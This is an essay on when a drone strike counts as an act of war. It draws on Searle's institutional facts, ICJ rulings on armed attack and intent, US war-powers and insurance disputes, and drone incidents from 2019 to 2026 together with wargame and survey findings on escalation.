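Even if an inquiry establishes who could have stopped the strike on the lorry, the neutral country's government still has to decide how to classify it. The strike could be an accident that calls for an apology and compensation, an unlawful use of force, or an attack that the country may answer with its own forces. Johnson and Verdicchio would look at the meaning governments give the strike. International lawyers mostly look at how much damage it did, and some also consider what the attacker meant to hit.

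### "X counts as Y in context C"

Johnson and Verdicchio write that a drone's strike counts as an act of war because of the meaning that institutional actors, such as the governments of the nations at war, associate with it. They make this point in a single sentence and don't develop it, but the philosopher John Searle built a theory around the words "counts as".

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts. A brute fact, such as that Mount Everest has snow near its summit, would be true even if nobody had ever thought about it. An institutional fact, such as that a certain piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, is true only as long as people collectively accept it. Institutional facts depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In Searle's example, bills issued by the American government's printing bureau (X) count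 as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle calls these rules "constitutive" because, like the rules of chess, they create the activity they govern. People could drive without a rule about which side of the road to use, but they couldn't checkmate anyone without the rules of chess.

In the lorry case, X is an explosion that kills a driver, Y is an act of war, and C is the political and legal setting. The explosion is a brute fact, but the border is not. In Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), a debate about Searle's book of the same title, Smith contrasts the planet Earth, whose existence is a brute fact, with Utah, whose existence is an institutional fact. The neutral country exists as Utah does, so even whether the drone crossed a border depends on what people accept.

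Institutional facts matter because they carry rights and duties. *The Construction of Social Reality*, a London Review of Books review of Searle's book, explains that people can organise to shoot and kill without being engaged in war. If a strike counts as an act of war, allies may have to help, an insurer may refuse to pay, and a president may need the legislature's permission to continue.

Searle thinks that whether something is a war depends partly on whether people think it is one. *Searlen illustraatiot*, a Finnish blog post by Karvinen, quotes his example of a Paris cocktail party that gets so out of hand that it causes more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle says it is still not a war, because "part of being a war is being thought to be a war". Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact* (1995) gives a real example, in which American officials called the fighting in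 Korea a "United Nations police action" because they had not followed the constitutional procedures for starting a war.

Korea is an awkward example for the theory, though, because almost everyone now calls it the Korean War. If something is a war because people think it is, we need to know whose opinion counts. Searle also points out that a prizefight requires two boxers to cooperate, whereas a man can attack someone in an alley without the victim's cooperation. Some wars have begun rather like prizefights, with declarations on both sides, but the strike on the lorry is more like the attack in the alley.

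### Who decides what a strike counts as

In Johnson and Verdicchio's example, the governments are already at war, so each new strike counts as part of that war. But the state that launched the lorry drone is not at war with the neutral country, so someone has to decide whether the strike changes that.

The attacking government knows what it ordered, but has a reason to call the strike an accident. The victim's government has a better claim to decide whether it was an act of war, and the International Court of Justice gave it a formal role in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had defended its support for the contra rebels as collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping Nicaragua's neighbours resist an armed attack. The court ruled in 1986 that the victim state itself must "form and declare the view that it has been so attacked", and that another state can't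 do this on its behalf.

The judges then looked at how Nicaragua's neighbours had behaved. El Salvador first publicly declared itself the victim of an armed attack in August 1984, almost three years after the American operations began. In the Security Council in spring 1984, Costa Rica did not accuse Nicaragua of an armed attack. Honduras complained of aggression but did not say that it had asked the United States for help. The court treated this as evidence that these states had not seen themselves as victims of an armed attack at the time.

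What the victim says matters in law, but it does not settle whether there was an armed attack. El Salvador eventually declared that it had been attacked, and the court still found that supplying weapons to Salvadoran rebels would not have been an armed attack. If the lorry had crashed because of a burst tyre, the neutral country could not make the crash an armed attack by declaring it one. But if the country's government accepts that the drone strike was an accident, its allies cannot justify going to war by saying it was attacked.

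The UN Security Council can also determine that a state has committed an act of aggression, although any of its five permanent members can veto this. Often there is no agreement on whether a strike was an act of war. Enemark (2023) notes in *Moralities of Drone Violence* that after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq, American officials described the strike as both defence and justice, Iraq's prime minister called it an assassination, and neither the United States nor Iran seemed to think they were at war.

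### From "war" to "armed attack"

Governments have long avoided the word "war" when it was inconvenient. They gained a new reason to do so in 1928, when they renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact. Japan and China fought on an enormous scale from 1937, but neither declared war for more than four years, and Japan called the fighting the "China Incident".

The UN Charter of 1945 was meant to close this loophole. Article 2(4) bans the "threat or use of force" between states, whatever they call it, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also apply to armed conflict between states even if one of them denies that there is a war.

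If the strike on the lorry was a use of force, it was unlawful unless an exception such as self-defence applied. If it was also an armed attack, the neutral country may use force in response. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, regardless of the weapon, so the same tests apply whether the attacker used a drone, a shell or a piloted aircraft.

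### Scale and effects

The Nicaragua judgment is the main source for the view that an armed attack is graver than other uses of force. The International Court of Justice said that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. It said that sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have counted as one, rather than as a "mere frontier incident", because of its "scale and effects".

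The judges did not say how many deaths or how much damage this requires, but their rulings on what the United States had done give some idea of what counts as force at all:

| American conduct | The court's view |
|---|---|
| Mining Nicaraguan waters and attacking ports and oil installations | Use of force |
| Arming and training the contras | Threat or use of force |
| Giving the contras money | Unlawful intervention, but not a use of force |
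| Military manoeuvres near the border | Not shown to be an unlawful threat |

The strike on the lorry killed one person just inside the border, much like a frontier incident. It was probably a use of force but not an armed attack. Even whether it was a use of force is open to dispute. Among legal scholars, Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell think very minor force falls outside the Charter's ban, while Tom Ruys thinks the ban has no such threshold. If the strike was only a use of force, the neutral country can protest, demand compensation and expel diplomats, but it can't bomb the base that launched the drone.

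This approach has a clear advantage over relying on what governments say because it gives deaths in a weak country the same weight as deaths in a powerful one. An attacker also can't make the destruction of a town count for less by calling the attack an incident.

But this threshold leaves victims of smaller attacks in a difficult position. Judge Robert Jennings objected in the Nicaragua case that the Charter's drafters had expected the United Nations to protect such states with its own forces, which were never created. He thought it dangerous to define self-defence too narrowly when nobody else would help. Drones make the problem worse because they are well suited to small, repeated attacks. An army that launched a hundred drones along a border might hit several lorries in the neighbouring country, with each strike too minor to be an armed attack. The court has since considered a series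 of incidents together, which suggests that small attacks might add up to an armed attack.

Scale and effects also seem to leave out the attacker's intent. A drone that deliberately killed the neutral country's prime minister might do no more physical damage than the one that hit the lorry, but hardly anyone would call the killing a frontier incident. The Nicaragua judges said they knew too little about the "possible motivations" behind some cross-border incursions to decide easily whether they were armed attacks.

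### Whom the attacker meant to hit

The International Court of Justice (2003) paid more attention to the attacker's aim in the Oil Platforms case, which arose from the Iran-Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, injuring ten sailors, and the United States attacked more platforms. It claimed self-defence both times, and the court rejected both claims.

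One reason was that the United States had not proved who was responsible. Its satellite images were unclear. Its witness to the missile's flight had not seen the launch and gave a statement ten years later. Mines found near the *Samuel B. Roberts* had serial numbers matching Iranian mines, but Iraq had been laying mines too. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The neutral country could have similar trouble proving whose drone hit the lorry.

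The judges also considered whom the weapons were meant to hit. They reasoned that even if Iran had fired the missile, it came from more than 100 kilometres away, so it could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* specifically and was simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. Another American-flagged ship, the *Bridgeton*, had struck a mine, but nobody had shown that whoever laid it specifically intended to harm that ship or other American vessels. The court concluded that these incidents, even taken together, were not an armed attack on the United States.

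A small attack may still count as an armed attack. The court left open whether mining a single warship could be enough, so the attacker's identity and aim may matter more than the number of ships hit.

### A weapon that chose its own target

The missile in that case resembled the lorry drone in that people chose where to send it and its guidance equipment found the target, a ship. According to the United States, this type of missile flew straight until it neared its objective, then locked on to a target up to 12 degrees to either side of its course.

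The officer in the lorry case likewise aimed at any rocket launchers that might be in an area, and did not mean to hit anything in the neutral country. On the court's reasoning, the strike was probably not an armed attack on that country. This seems right if the officer kept the search area on the enemy's side of the border and jamming pushed the drone over the border.

But if an attack must be aimed at a specific target, a state could use autonomous weapons as an excuse. It could set drones to attack any military vehicle in a region where several countries' forces operate, and none of those countries could show that it was the target. William Taft, the State Department's senior lawyer, made a similar objection to the judgment in 2004, arguing that a state should not lose its right of self-defence because the attacker fired indiscriminately. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal article, also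 concludes that the court dealt with self-defence inadequately.

A narrower reading of the judgment avoids much of this problem. Ships of many countries were sailing in the Gulf, and the judges had to decide whether anyone had attacked the United States in particular. On this reading, a missile programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters could still have been an attack on Kuwait. An officer who deliberately draws a search area inside the neutral country is likewise attacking that country, even if the software picks the lorry. The officer's inputs would then be better evidence of the officer's aim than the drone's choice of target.

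This requires investigators to find the relevant intention among many people, since the drone itself has no intentions. Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, warn that with increasingly autonomous weapons the location of intent becomes "diffused and confused". They mainly discuss crimes during a war, but the same difficulty arises at its start. A planner may have chosen the region, an officer the area and an engineer the target description, without any of them wanting to hit a neutral lorry.

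Some future weapons might be harder to treat this way. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) suggests that if armies ever use weapons that can change their own rules beyond a set framework, it may be fairer to treat those weapons like organs of the state. That could make the state responsible for what such a weapon did, but it would be odd to conclude that the state intended to attack a neutral country if none of its officials intended to.

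Intent may also be one of several considerations. *Prohibited Force* (2024) treats hostile or coercive intent as an indication that an act is a use of force. A post in the Lieber Institute's *Regulating Military Force Series* discusses a weapons test in space whose debris destroys another state's satellite. The damage is physical and serious, but unintended. According to the post, it is doubtful that this is enough for a prohibited use of force, but deliberately creating dangerous debris is unlikely to look like a mere accident. An officer who launches a drone near a border, knowing that its navigation often fails there, takes a similar risk.

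### Honest mistakes

The attacking army may mistake the lorry for an enemy rocket launcher, and the neutral country may then wrongly believe that it was attacked deliberately.

Lawyers disagree about whether mistakes like the army's excuse a state. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) discusses the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020, apparently after mistaking it for a missile. One possible rule excuses a state that made an honest mistake, and another excuses it only if the mistake was also reasonable. The paper favors strict liability, under which the state is responsible even if its mistake was honest and reasonable.

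If the mistake only has to be honest, the army could escape responsibility even though the officer never checked the map. If it must also be reasonable, investigators would have to ask how often the software misidentified lorries and whether the officer had planned for jamming. It is also unclear whose mistake this was. The officer had beliefs about the area and how well the drone would work there, but none about the lorry, and the software that misclassified the lorry has no beliefs.

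Strict liability avoids these questions. It would be harsh if it sent people to prison, but the usual remedy between states is compensation, and the neutral country did nothing to create the risk. A state can also be liable for a mistaken strike without having committed an armed attack. That seems the fairest result in the lorry case, because the driver's family should be compensated whatever the officer believed, but one mistake should not give any state the right to respond with force.

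A neutral country might mistake the strike for the start of an invasion and attack the launch base. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", with no room for a state's own discretion. A sincere belief that the country was under attack would therefore not be enough. This standard is hard to meet when a government may have only minutes to decide, and Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, says the implications of such mistakes have not yet been fully worked out. The state that launched the drone could make the mistake less likely by quickly giving the neutral country the drone's search area and flight log.

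The three answers diverge more clearly if we change the facts:

| What happened | Meaning | Scale and effects | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lorry hit by mistake | Depends on what the neutral government says and others accept | Probably not an armed attack | Not an attack on the neutral country |
| One lorry hit deliberately, as a threat | The same, but "accident" is harder to believe | Probably not an armed attack | Possibly an armed attack |
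| Forty drones with a faulty map hit a town and kill 200 people | The same, but "incident" is harder to accept | Armed attack | Not an armed attack, unless recklessness is enough |

The last case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that intention determines whether a strike is an act of war. Few governments would wait for proof of what the attacker intended while drones were still hitting the town.

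### Are drone strikes "hostilities"?

National institutions also decide what counts as war for their own purposes. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval from Congress generally has to end their involvement within 60 days of reporting it, or 90 if the forces need more time to withdraw safely.

In 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign in Libya and used armed drones. When the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities ran out, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities. It said American forces were not in sustained fighting, were not on the ground and faced little danger of casualties. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the mission, the risk to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited.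 John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, pointed to the drone attacks and said the argument didn't "pass the straight-face test". Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly disagreed with it too.

The Trump administration used a similar argument for its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, which began in September 2025. By early November, when the 60 days ran out, the strikes had killed more than 60 people. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. Officials explained that drones carried out most of them, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

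Yet a month earlier the administration had told Congress that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, a claim it used to justify killing suspected smugglers without trial. "Armed conflict" and "hostilities" come from different bodies of law, so a government could in principle accept one term and reject the other. But the House committee behind the 1973 law had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new term somewhat broader, so it is hard to see how the strikes could be part of an armed conflict without also being hostilities.

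Defenders of the argument can rightly say that Congress passed the law after Vietnam partly to stop presidents from putting American soldiers in danger without its consent. But Congress also has a say over war because attacking people abroad can make enemies and draw the country into a larger conflict. If only the risk to American forces matters, a drone campaign could kill thousands of people without counting as hostilities, as long as none of them could shoot back.

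The argument applies poorly to the 2026 war with Iran. Iran had fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the year before, so attacking Iran clearly put American forces at risk. The argument would apply easily to the lorry, since its driver posed no danger to the officer and the soldier. But it would apply just as easily if they had hit the lorry on purpose, which suggests it is a poor test of whether a strike is an act of war.

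### War exclusions in insurance

Whether insurance covers the lorry's owner may depend on another definition of war, because many policies exclude damage caused by war. American courts have interpreted these exclusions for decades, and they don't always agree with governments about what counts as war.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Congress declared war the next day. In 1944 the Supreme Court of Idaho ordered an insurer to pay for the death of a sailor killed in the attack, because the United States was not yet formally at war. Two years later a federal appeals court held that war had begun with the attack itself. It therefore denied an extra payment for accidental death to the widow of Captain Mervyn Bennion, who had commanded a battleship there. Courts also disagreed about whether soldiers killed in Korea had died in a war.

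More recent cases have depended on who attacked and how. Palestinian militants hijacked a Pan Am airliner in 1970 and blew it up in Cairo. A federal appeals court decided in 1974 that this was not war, because the hijackers were not a government or anything close to one. The American government blamed the Russian military for malware that spread to the drug company Merck, but a New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that an insurance exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" did not cover a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with a war.

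A military drone on a combat mission fits such exclusions much better. A court could easily decide that the lorry owner's loss resulted from war, even though the neutral country was not at war and had suffered no armed attack. Insurance courts decide which risks an insurer agreed to cover, and often resolve doubts in the customer's favour, whereas international lawyers decide when a country may use force. In Searle's terms, the same X can count as different things in these two contexts.

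### Does the meaning come down to power?

These examples also support a serious objection to Johnson and Verdicchio's answer. The American government called Korea a police action and said that Libya and the boat strikes were not hostilities, and in each case the operation went ahead. If whether a strike is an act of war depends on the meaning institutions give it, then perhaps a strike is an act of war only when the powerful find it useful to call it one.

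Searle's defenders can reply that one government's announcement is not collective acceptance. Leezenberg (2011) points out that hyperinflation or revolution can follow when people stop believing in the value of money or the legitimacy of a president. Even a powerful government needs other people to accept its claims. The attacking state can call the strike on the lorry an incident, but it can't make the neutral country, its allies and its courts agree.

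Acceptance may not be freely given, though. The London Review of Books questions whether "we" accept our institutions the way Searle suggests, since people often dispute the rules. A small country that depends on its attacker for gas may agree to call the strike an accident because it can't risk losing its supply. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that they are describing how strikes come to count as acts of war, not claiming that the process is fair. But then their answer gives the neutral government little help in deciding what it ought to say.

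A better reply is that people who have accepted a general rule can still be wrong about whether it applies in a particular case. A forged banknote is still a forgery even if every shopkeeper accepts it. Likewise, governments collectively accepted the Charter's rules on force, and under those rules the bombing of a town can be an armed attack even if the victim's government is too frightened to say so. The first two answers are then compatible, because institutions gave the term "armed attack" its meaning, and under that meaning an attack's scale and effects largely decide whether it qualifies.

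Strong states have more influence over the rules and can often ignore a ruling against them. The United States refused to take part in the later stage of the Nicaragua case, lost, and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. But the judgment gave other governments and lawyers a standard for criticising the United States, which they would not have if an armed attack were whatever the strongest state said it was.

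An "act of war" can mean either an act that a state *may* treat as the start of a war or one that it *does* treat that way. The law helps mainly with the first meaning, and in the lorry case it probably doesn't allow the neutral country to respond with force. Johnson and Verdicchio's answer is more useful for explaining what states actually do. The neutral government could accept an apology for the driver's death, or it could mobilise its army over a strike that no court would call an armed attack.

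## How governments have responded to drone strikes and shootdowns

Governments rarely treat a single drone incident as the start of a war, even when they describe it in strong terms. None of the seven incidents below led to a declaration of war, though two came during a ceasefire in a war that had already begun.

| Incident | What each side called it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019: Iran shoots down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone | US: an "unprovoked attack". Iran: self-defence against a spy drone | Trump called off air strikes, and the US launched a cyberattack |
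| January 2020: an American Reaper kills the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq | US: defence and justice. Iran: an act of war. Iraq: an assassination | Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops |
| September 2025: about 20 Russian drones enter Poland | Poland: an "act of aggression", but not a state of war. Russia: it had no targets in Poland | NATO held consultations and started a new air defence mission |
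| December 2025: a CIA drone reportedly hits a dock in Venezuela | Trump: the US had hit a "big facility". Venezuela: no comment at first | The wider American campaign continued |
| May 2026: Iran shoots down an American MQ-1 during a ceasefire | US: one of several "aggressive Iranian actions" | The US bombed Iran, and Iran attacked in return |
| June 2026: a drone hits a cargo ship near the Strait of Hormuz | Trump: a ceasefire violation. An Iranian politician: "ceasefire management" | The US bombed Iran the next day |
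| November 2026: a Ukrainian naval drone hits a Russian warship at Benghazi, and two Libyan officers die | Ukraine: self-defence against Russia. Libya's rival authorities: blamed Ukraine or each other | The army in eastern Libya threatened to retaliate |

When a government holds back, its behaviour shows which considerations it takes seriously. Its restraint does not refute the legal tests, because they concern what a state may do.

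### Losing a drone in 2019 and in 2026

Iran and the United States disagreed mainly about where the Global Hawk was when Iran shot it down in June 2019. Iran told the United Nations in its *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019) that the drone had switched off its identification equipment, ignored radio warnings and entered Iranian airspace. Iran invoked the right of self-defence and said it "does not seek war". The Pentagon said the drone was in international airspace, about 34 kilometres from Iran, according to The Times of Israel's *After downing drone, Iran at UN accuses Washington of ‘provocative act’*.

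Trump initially suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake. That excuse did not help Iran, which was claiming that the shootdown was lawful self-defence. Trump then prepared to strike three targets, but called the strikes off after a general estimated that they could kill 150 people. According to the German broadcaster DW, Trump wrote that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Trump also said that he had not given final approval, so it is unclear how close the strikes came to happening.

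The drone had cost about $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody was in it and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). Iran may have made the same distinction between drones and crews. According to USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, Iran said that an American P-8 aircraft with 35 people aboard had also entered its airspace and that it had chosen not to shoot. It was convenient for Iran to say this afterwards, but Iran was also telling Washington that it had avoided killing Americans.

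In late May 2026 Iran shot down an MQ-1 Predator, a much cheaper drone, and this time the United States bombed Iran. The Associated Press (2026) reports that American aircraft hit air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones over a weekend. The American command for the region called the strikes "measured and deliberate". Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that the Americans had hit a telecommunications tower and that the Guard had attacked in return. Kuwait was soon firing at incoming drones and missiles.

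The American strikes in May 2026 show that a government may retaliate for the loss of an aircraft with nobody aboard, but they don't show that the United States had become readier to fight over a drone. In 2019 the United States and Iran were not at war, and a strike that killed 150 people might have started one. By May 2026 they were three months into a war and a few weeks into a ceasefire that had already seen repeated attacks, so another round of strikes changed much less. The American command also listed the shootdown as only one of several Iranian actions, and said that the attack drones threatened ships. American forces might have bombed the same sites even if the Predator had returned safely.

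Two Turkish shootdowns of Russian aircraft in 2015 allow a fairer comparison, because they involved the same countries and happened about a month apart. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew probably explains much of the difference, but the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey, and a second loss may provoke more anger than a first.

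### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg compared the two kinds of loss under the same conditions by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to propose a response to a crisis between two invented countries. One of them, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over its neighbour, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane that does similar work, and that all four people aboard had died.

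| Number of teams that | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover or destroy what was left | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

People who had lost a drone joked about it. One asked where to bury the survivors, and another wanted to send Katunia a bill. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

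Most teams that lost drones still worried about looking weak, and they proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a much stronger response, especially from a country that has few drones.

There were only seven games, but the result would be unlikely if the type of aircraft made no difference. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

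The games' design raises bigger doubts. All the players had American military backgrounds, and no opposing team could respond to their moves. No elected leaders took part, though they may care more about public anger than the players did. Because everyone aboard the MC-12 died, the games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing lives.

Lin-Greenberg addressed that last problem in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. Some read that the pilot had died, some that the enemy had captured the pilot, and some that rescuers had reached the pilot in time. On average, the officers chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. So they seem to have treated an attack on a crew as worse in itself, not only because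 of the deaths.

### Do other surveys agree?

An earlier American survey, reported in CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, found a similar gap. In 2016, researchers asked 259 Americans to imagine that a rival in a territorial dispute had shot down one of their country's aircraft. Only 23% approved of shooting down the rival's next military plane, crewed or not, if the lost aircraft was a drone, compared with 64% if it had a crew. A separate group of 656 people, many of whom had served in the military or worked with drones, gave similar answers.

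The same survey of 263 people in India found no statistically significant difference. Indians were also much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that the long conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made them more used to clashes across a disputed border. The researchers recruited both public samples online, so neither was representative, but the Indian answers are a reason not to assume that every government would react as American officers do.

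Drones may also lead to more attacks. In the American public sample, 72% would shoot down a rival's drone over disputed territory, but only 45% would shoot down a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg reports a similar result from another wargame. A country may shoot more often if it expects little retaliation. It may also send more aircraft when no pilots are at risk, which *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg at Boston University, calls a moral hazard.

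If governments behaved like the Americans in the survey, each lost drone would be about 36% as likely to provoke retaliation as a lost crewed aircraft (23 divided by 64). Drones would then have to cause about 2.8 times as many shootdowns to produce the same number of retaliations. Nobody knows whether they cause that many. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that leaders now use force in more situations, but that the confrontations "are not necessarily escalating". But *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American research organisation CNA, concludes that uncrewed systems can make both deliberate and inadvertent escalation more likely.

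### When a drone attacks

These experiments all measure how people react to losing their own aircraft. A state under attack is in a different position, because using an uncrewed aircraft removes the risk to the attacker's crew but not to people on the ground. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drone attacks are still less provocative, because they offend the target's honour less. That may be true of minor attacks, but the reaction to Soleimani's death does not seem to fit this argument.

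Two missiles from an American Reaper killed General Soleimani in his vehicle near Baghdad airport, along with four Iranian officers and five members of an Iraqi force, according to Enemark. American officials disagreed about the reasons. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Soleimani posed an imminent threat, while Defense Secretary Mark Esper had seen no specific evidence of danger to American embassies. Trump wrote that whether the threat was imminent did not really matter, given Soleimani's past. Agnès Callamard, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, doubted that the laws of war were the right ones to apply. She argued that, under human rights law, the United States had arbitrarily taken Soleimani's life.

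Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, who had signed the letter about the Global Hawk, called the killing an act of war. Five days after the strike, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq. Its foreign minister then said that Iran had finished its response and did not want a war. Hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air defence crew shot down the Ukrainian airliner PS752, killing all 176 people on board.

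Iran reacted far more to the Americans' deliberate killing of one of its most powerful officials than to the number of people the Reaper killed. It would probably have reacted in much the same way if an American pilot had fired the same missiles from a crewed aircraft instead of a drone.

CNN reported that the CIA had struck a remote dock in Venezuela where American officials believed a gang was storing drugs. No one reported any casualties. Trump had already said in a radio interview that a "big facility" had been destroyed, but the Venezuelan government had not commented publicly by the time Common Dreams relayed the story. The journalist Mehdi Hasan called the strike an act of war, but it would be up to Venezuela's government to ask allies for help or bring a claim.

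Silence may have suited the Venezuelan government, because acknowledging the strike would have forced it to respond or look weak. Even so, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas in early January 2026. That raid was part of a much larger campaign, not a consequence of the strike on the dock.

The dispute over the attack near Hormuz is more purely about how to interpret it. The drone hit a container ship off Oman a few hours after Iran had threatened vessels that used that route. No one was hurt. Trump said that Iran had violated the ceasefire. Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the Iranian parliament's national security commission, did not call the attack an accident. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that Iran governs the strait and that this was "ceasefire management".

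If Iran broke the ceasefire, the United States could claim to be responding to a breach, but if Iran was enforcing its own rules for the strait, the ship was at fault for ignoring them. The United States treated the attack as a ceasefire violation and bombed missile sites, drone sites and coastal radars. Both governments kept negotiating, so even the American government did not treat the violation as the end of the ceasefire. The attack's effects also went beyond the physical damage. A United Nations agency stopped moving stranded ships out of the strait afterward, with about 500 still waiting.

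### Two Libyan officers

The Benghazi strike is the most similar of the seven to the lorry case, because people died in a country that the attacker said it was not attacking. On 22 November 2026, a drone boat hit a Russian warship in the port, and two Libyan naval officers later died of their wounds. Ukraine's security service published a video of the strike. The country's foreign minister said that Ukraine respected Libya's sovereignty and was defending itself against Russia, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a newspaper in Benin.

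Ukraine's aim did not satisfy the army that controls eastern Libya and has close ties to Moscow. Three days after the strike, it promised to retaliate but did not say when or how. The Kremlin supported it and said that no state would leave an attempt on its soldiers' lives unpunished. The eastern government also wanted an inquiry into whether the drone had come from western Libya.

The UN-recognised government in Tripoli rejected all foreign military operations in Libya and condemned the Ukrainian president's comments about them. But it also blamed the east for inviting such attacks by hosting foreign forces. If a victim state has to declare that it has been attacked, the recognised government is the obvious one to do so, but the officers belonged to its rival.

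The attacker's intended target is a weaker defence here than in the lorry case. The officer who launched the lorry drone may have tried to keep it out of the neutral country, but Ukraine deliberately sent its drone into a Libyan port, even if it meant to hit only the Russians there. Ukraine's best argument is that a port loses some of its claim to protection from attack when it shelters an enemy warship.

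### Jamming and malfunction as excuses

No government involved in these seven incidents said that a drone had chosen its target by itself. A government came closest to that excuse after the drone incursion into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that drones had violated Polish airspace 19 times, and Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, reports 21 drones. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Nobody was hurt, but falling debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house.

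Russia's defence ministry said that the night's attack on Ukraine had included no targets in Poland, and offered to discuss the matter, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the council's work. Russia's ambassador told the council that the drones could not have flown as far as Poland, according to Brussels Signal's *Drums of war echo in UN Security Council* (2025). Neither admitted to an accident, but the chief of Belarus's general staff blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. He said that his forces had shot down some stray drones before they reached Poland, which is hard to reconcile with the ambassador's claim that the drones could not have flown that far.

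In the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025), Prime Minister Donald Tusk attributes earlier intrusions from Ukraine to errors, disorientation or minor provocations. But in this violation, many drones came directly from Belarus, just before a large Russian and Belarusian military exercise. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said that they "did not veer off course".

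The number of drones is weaker evidence of intention than it may seem, because one jammer can mislead many drones at once. Nineteen intrusions in one night would be very unlikely if the drones had strayed independently, but a single accident could send a whole group the wrong way. The direction and timing of the flights are more suspicious, though investigators would need the drones' programmed routes to be sure the incursion was deliberate. *UN warns of escalation risk after large-scale Russian drone incursion into Poland* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that a senior United Nations official said drones had never before flown so deep into a neighbouring country in such numbers, but that the UN could not verify what had happened.

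Trump was more open to the excuse. He said the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk and Sikorski publicly contradicted him (The Kyiv Independent, *Russian drone incursion into Poland could have been a mistake, Trump says*). A week later he would not say whether it was a mistake, but added, "They shouldn't have been there" (TVP World, *Russian drones should not have been that close to Poland, says Trump*). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless whatever Russia had intended, which would make jamming at most a partial excuse.

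Poland called the incursion by Russian drones an "act of aggression", according to Bloomberg Government's *Poland Seeks NATO Consultations After Downing Russian Drones* (2025), but Prime Minister Donald Tusk also said there was no reason to claim that the country was at war. Poland asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, rather than for help under Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The Polish government believed that Russia had acted deliberately but still responded mildly, probably partly because the drones did little damage and partly because fighting Russia would be dangerous.

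In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray during a Russian attack. They did not retaliate against Ukraine, and NATO's secretary general at the time said that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility. Poland was angrier about Russian drones that hurt nobody than about this missile, which killed two of its citizens. This supports the view that intention matters, but Poland's friendship with Ukraine may also explain the milder reaction.

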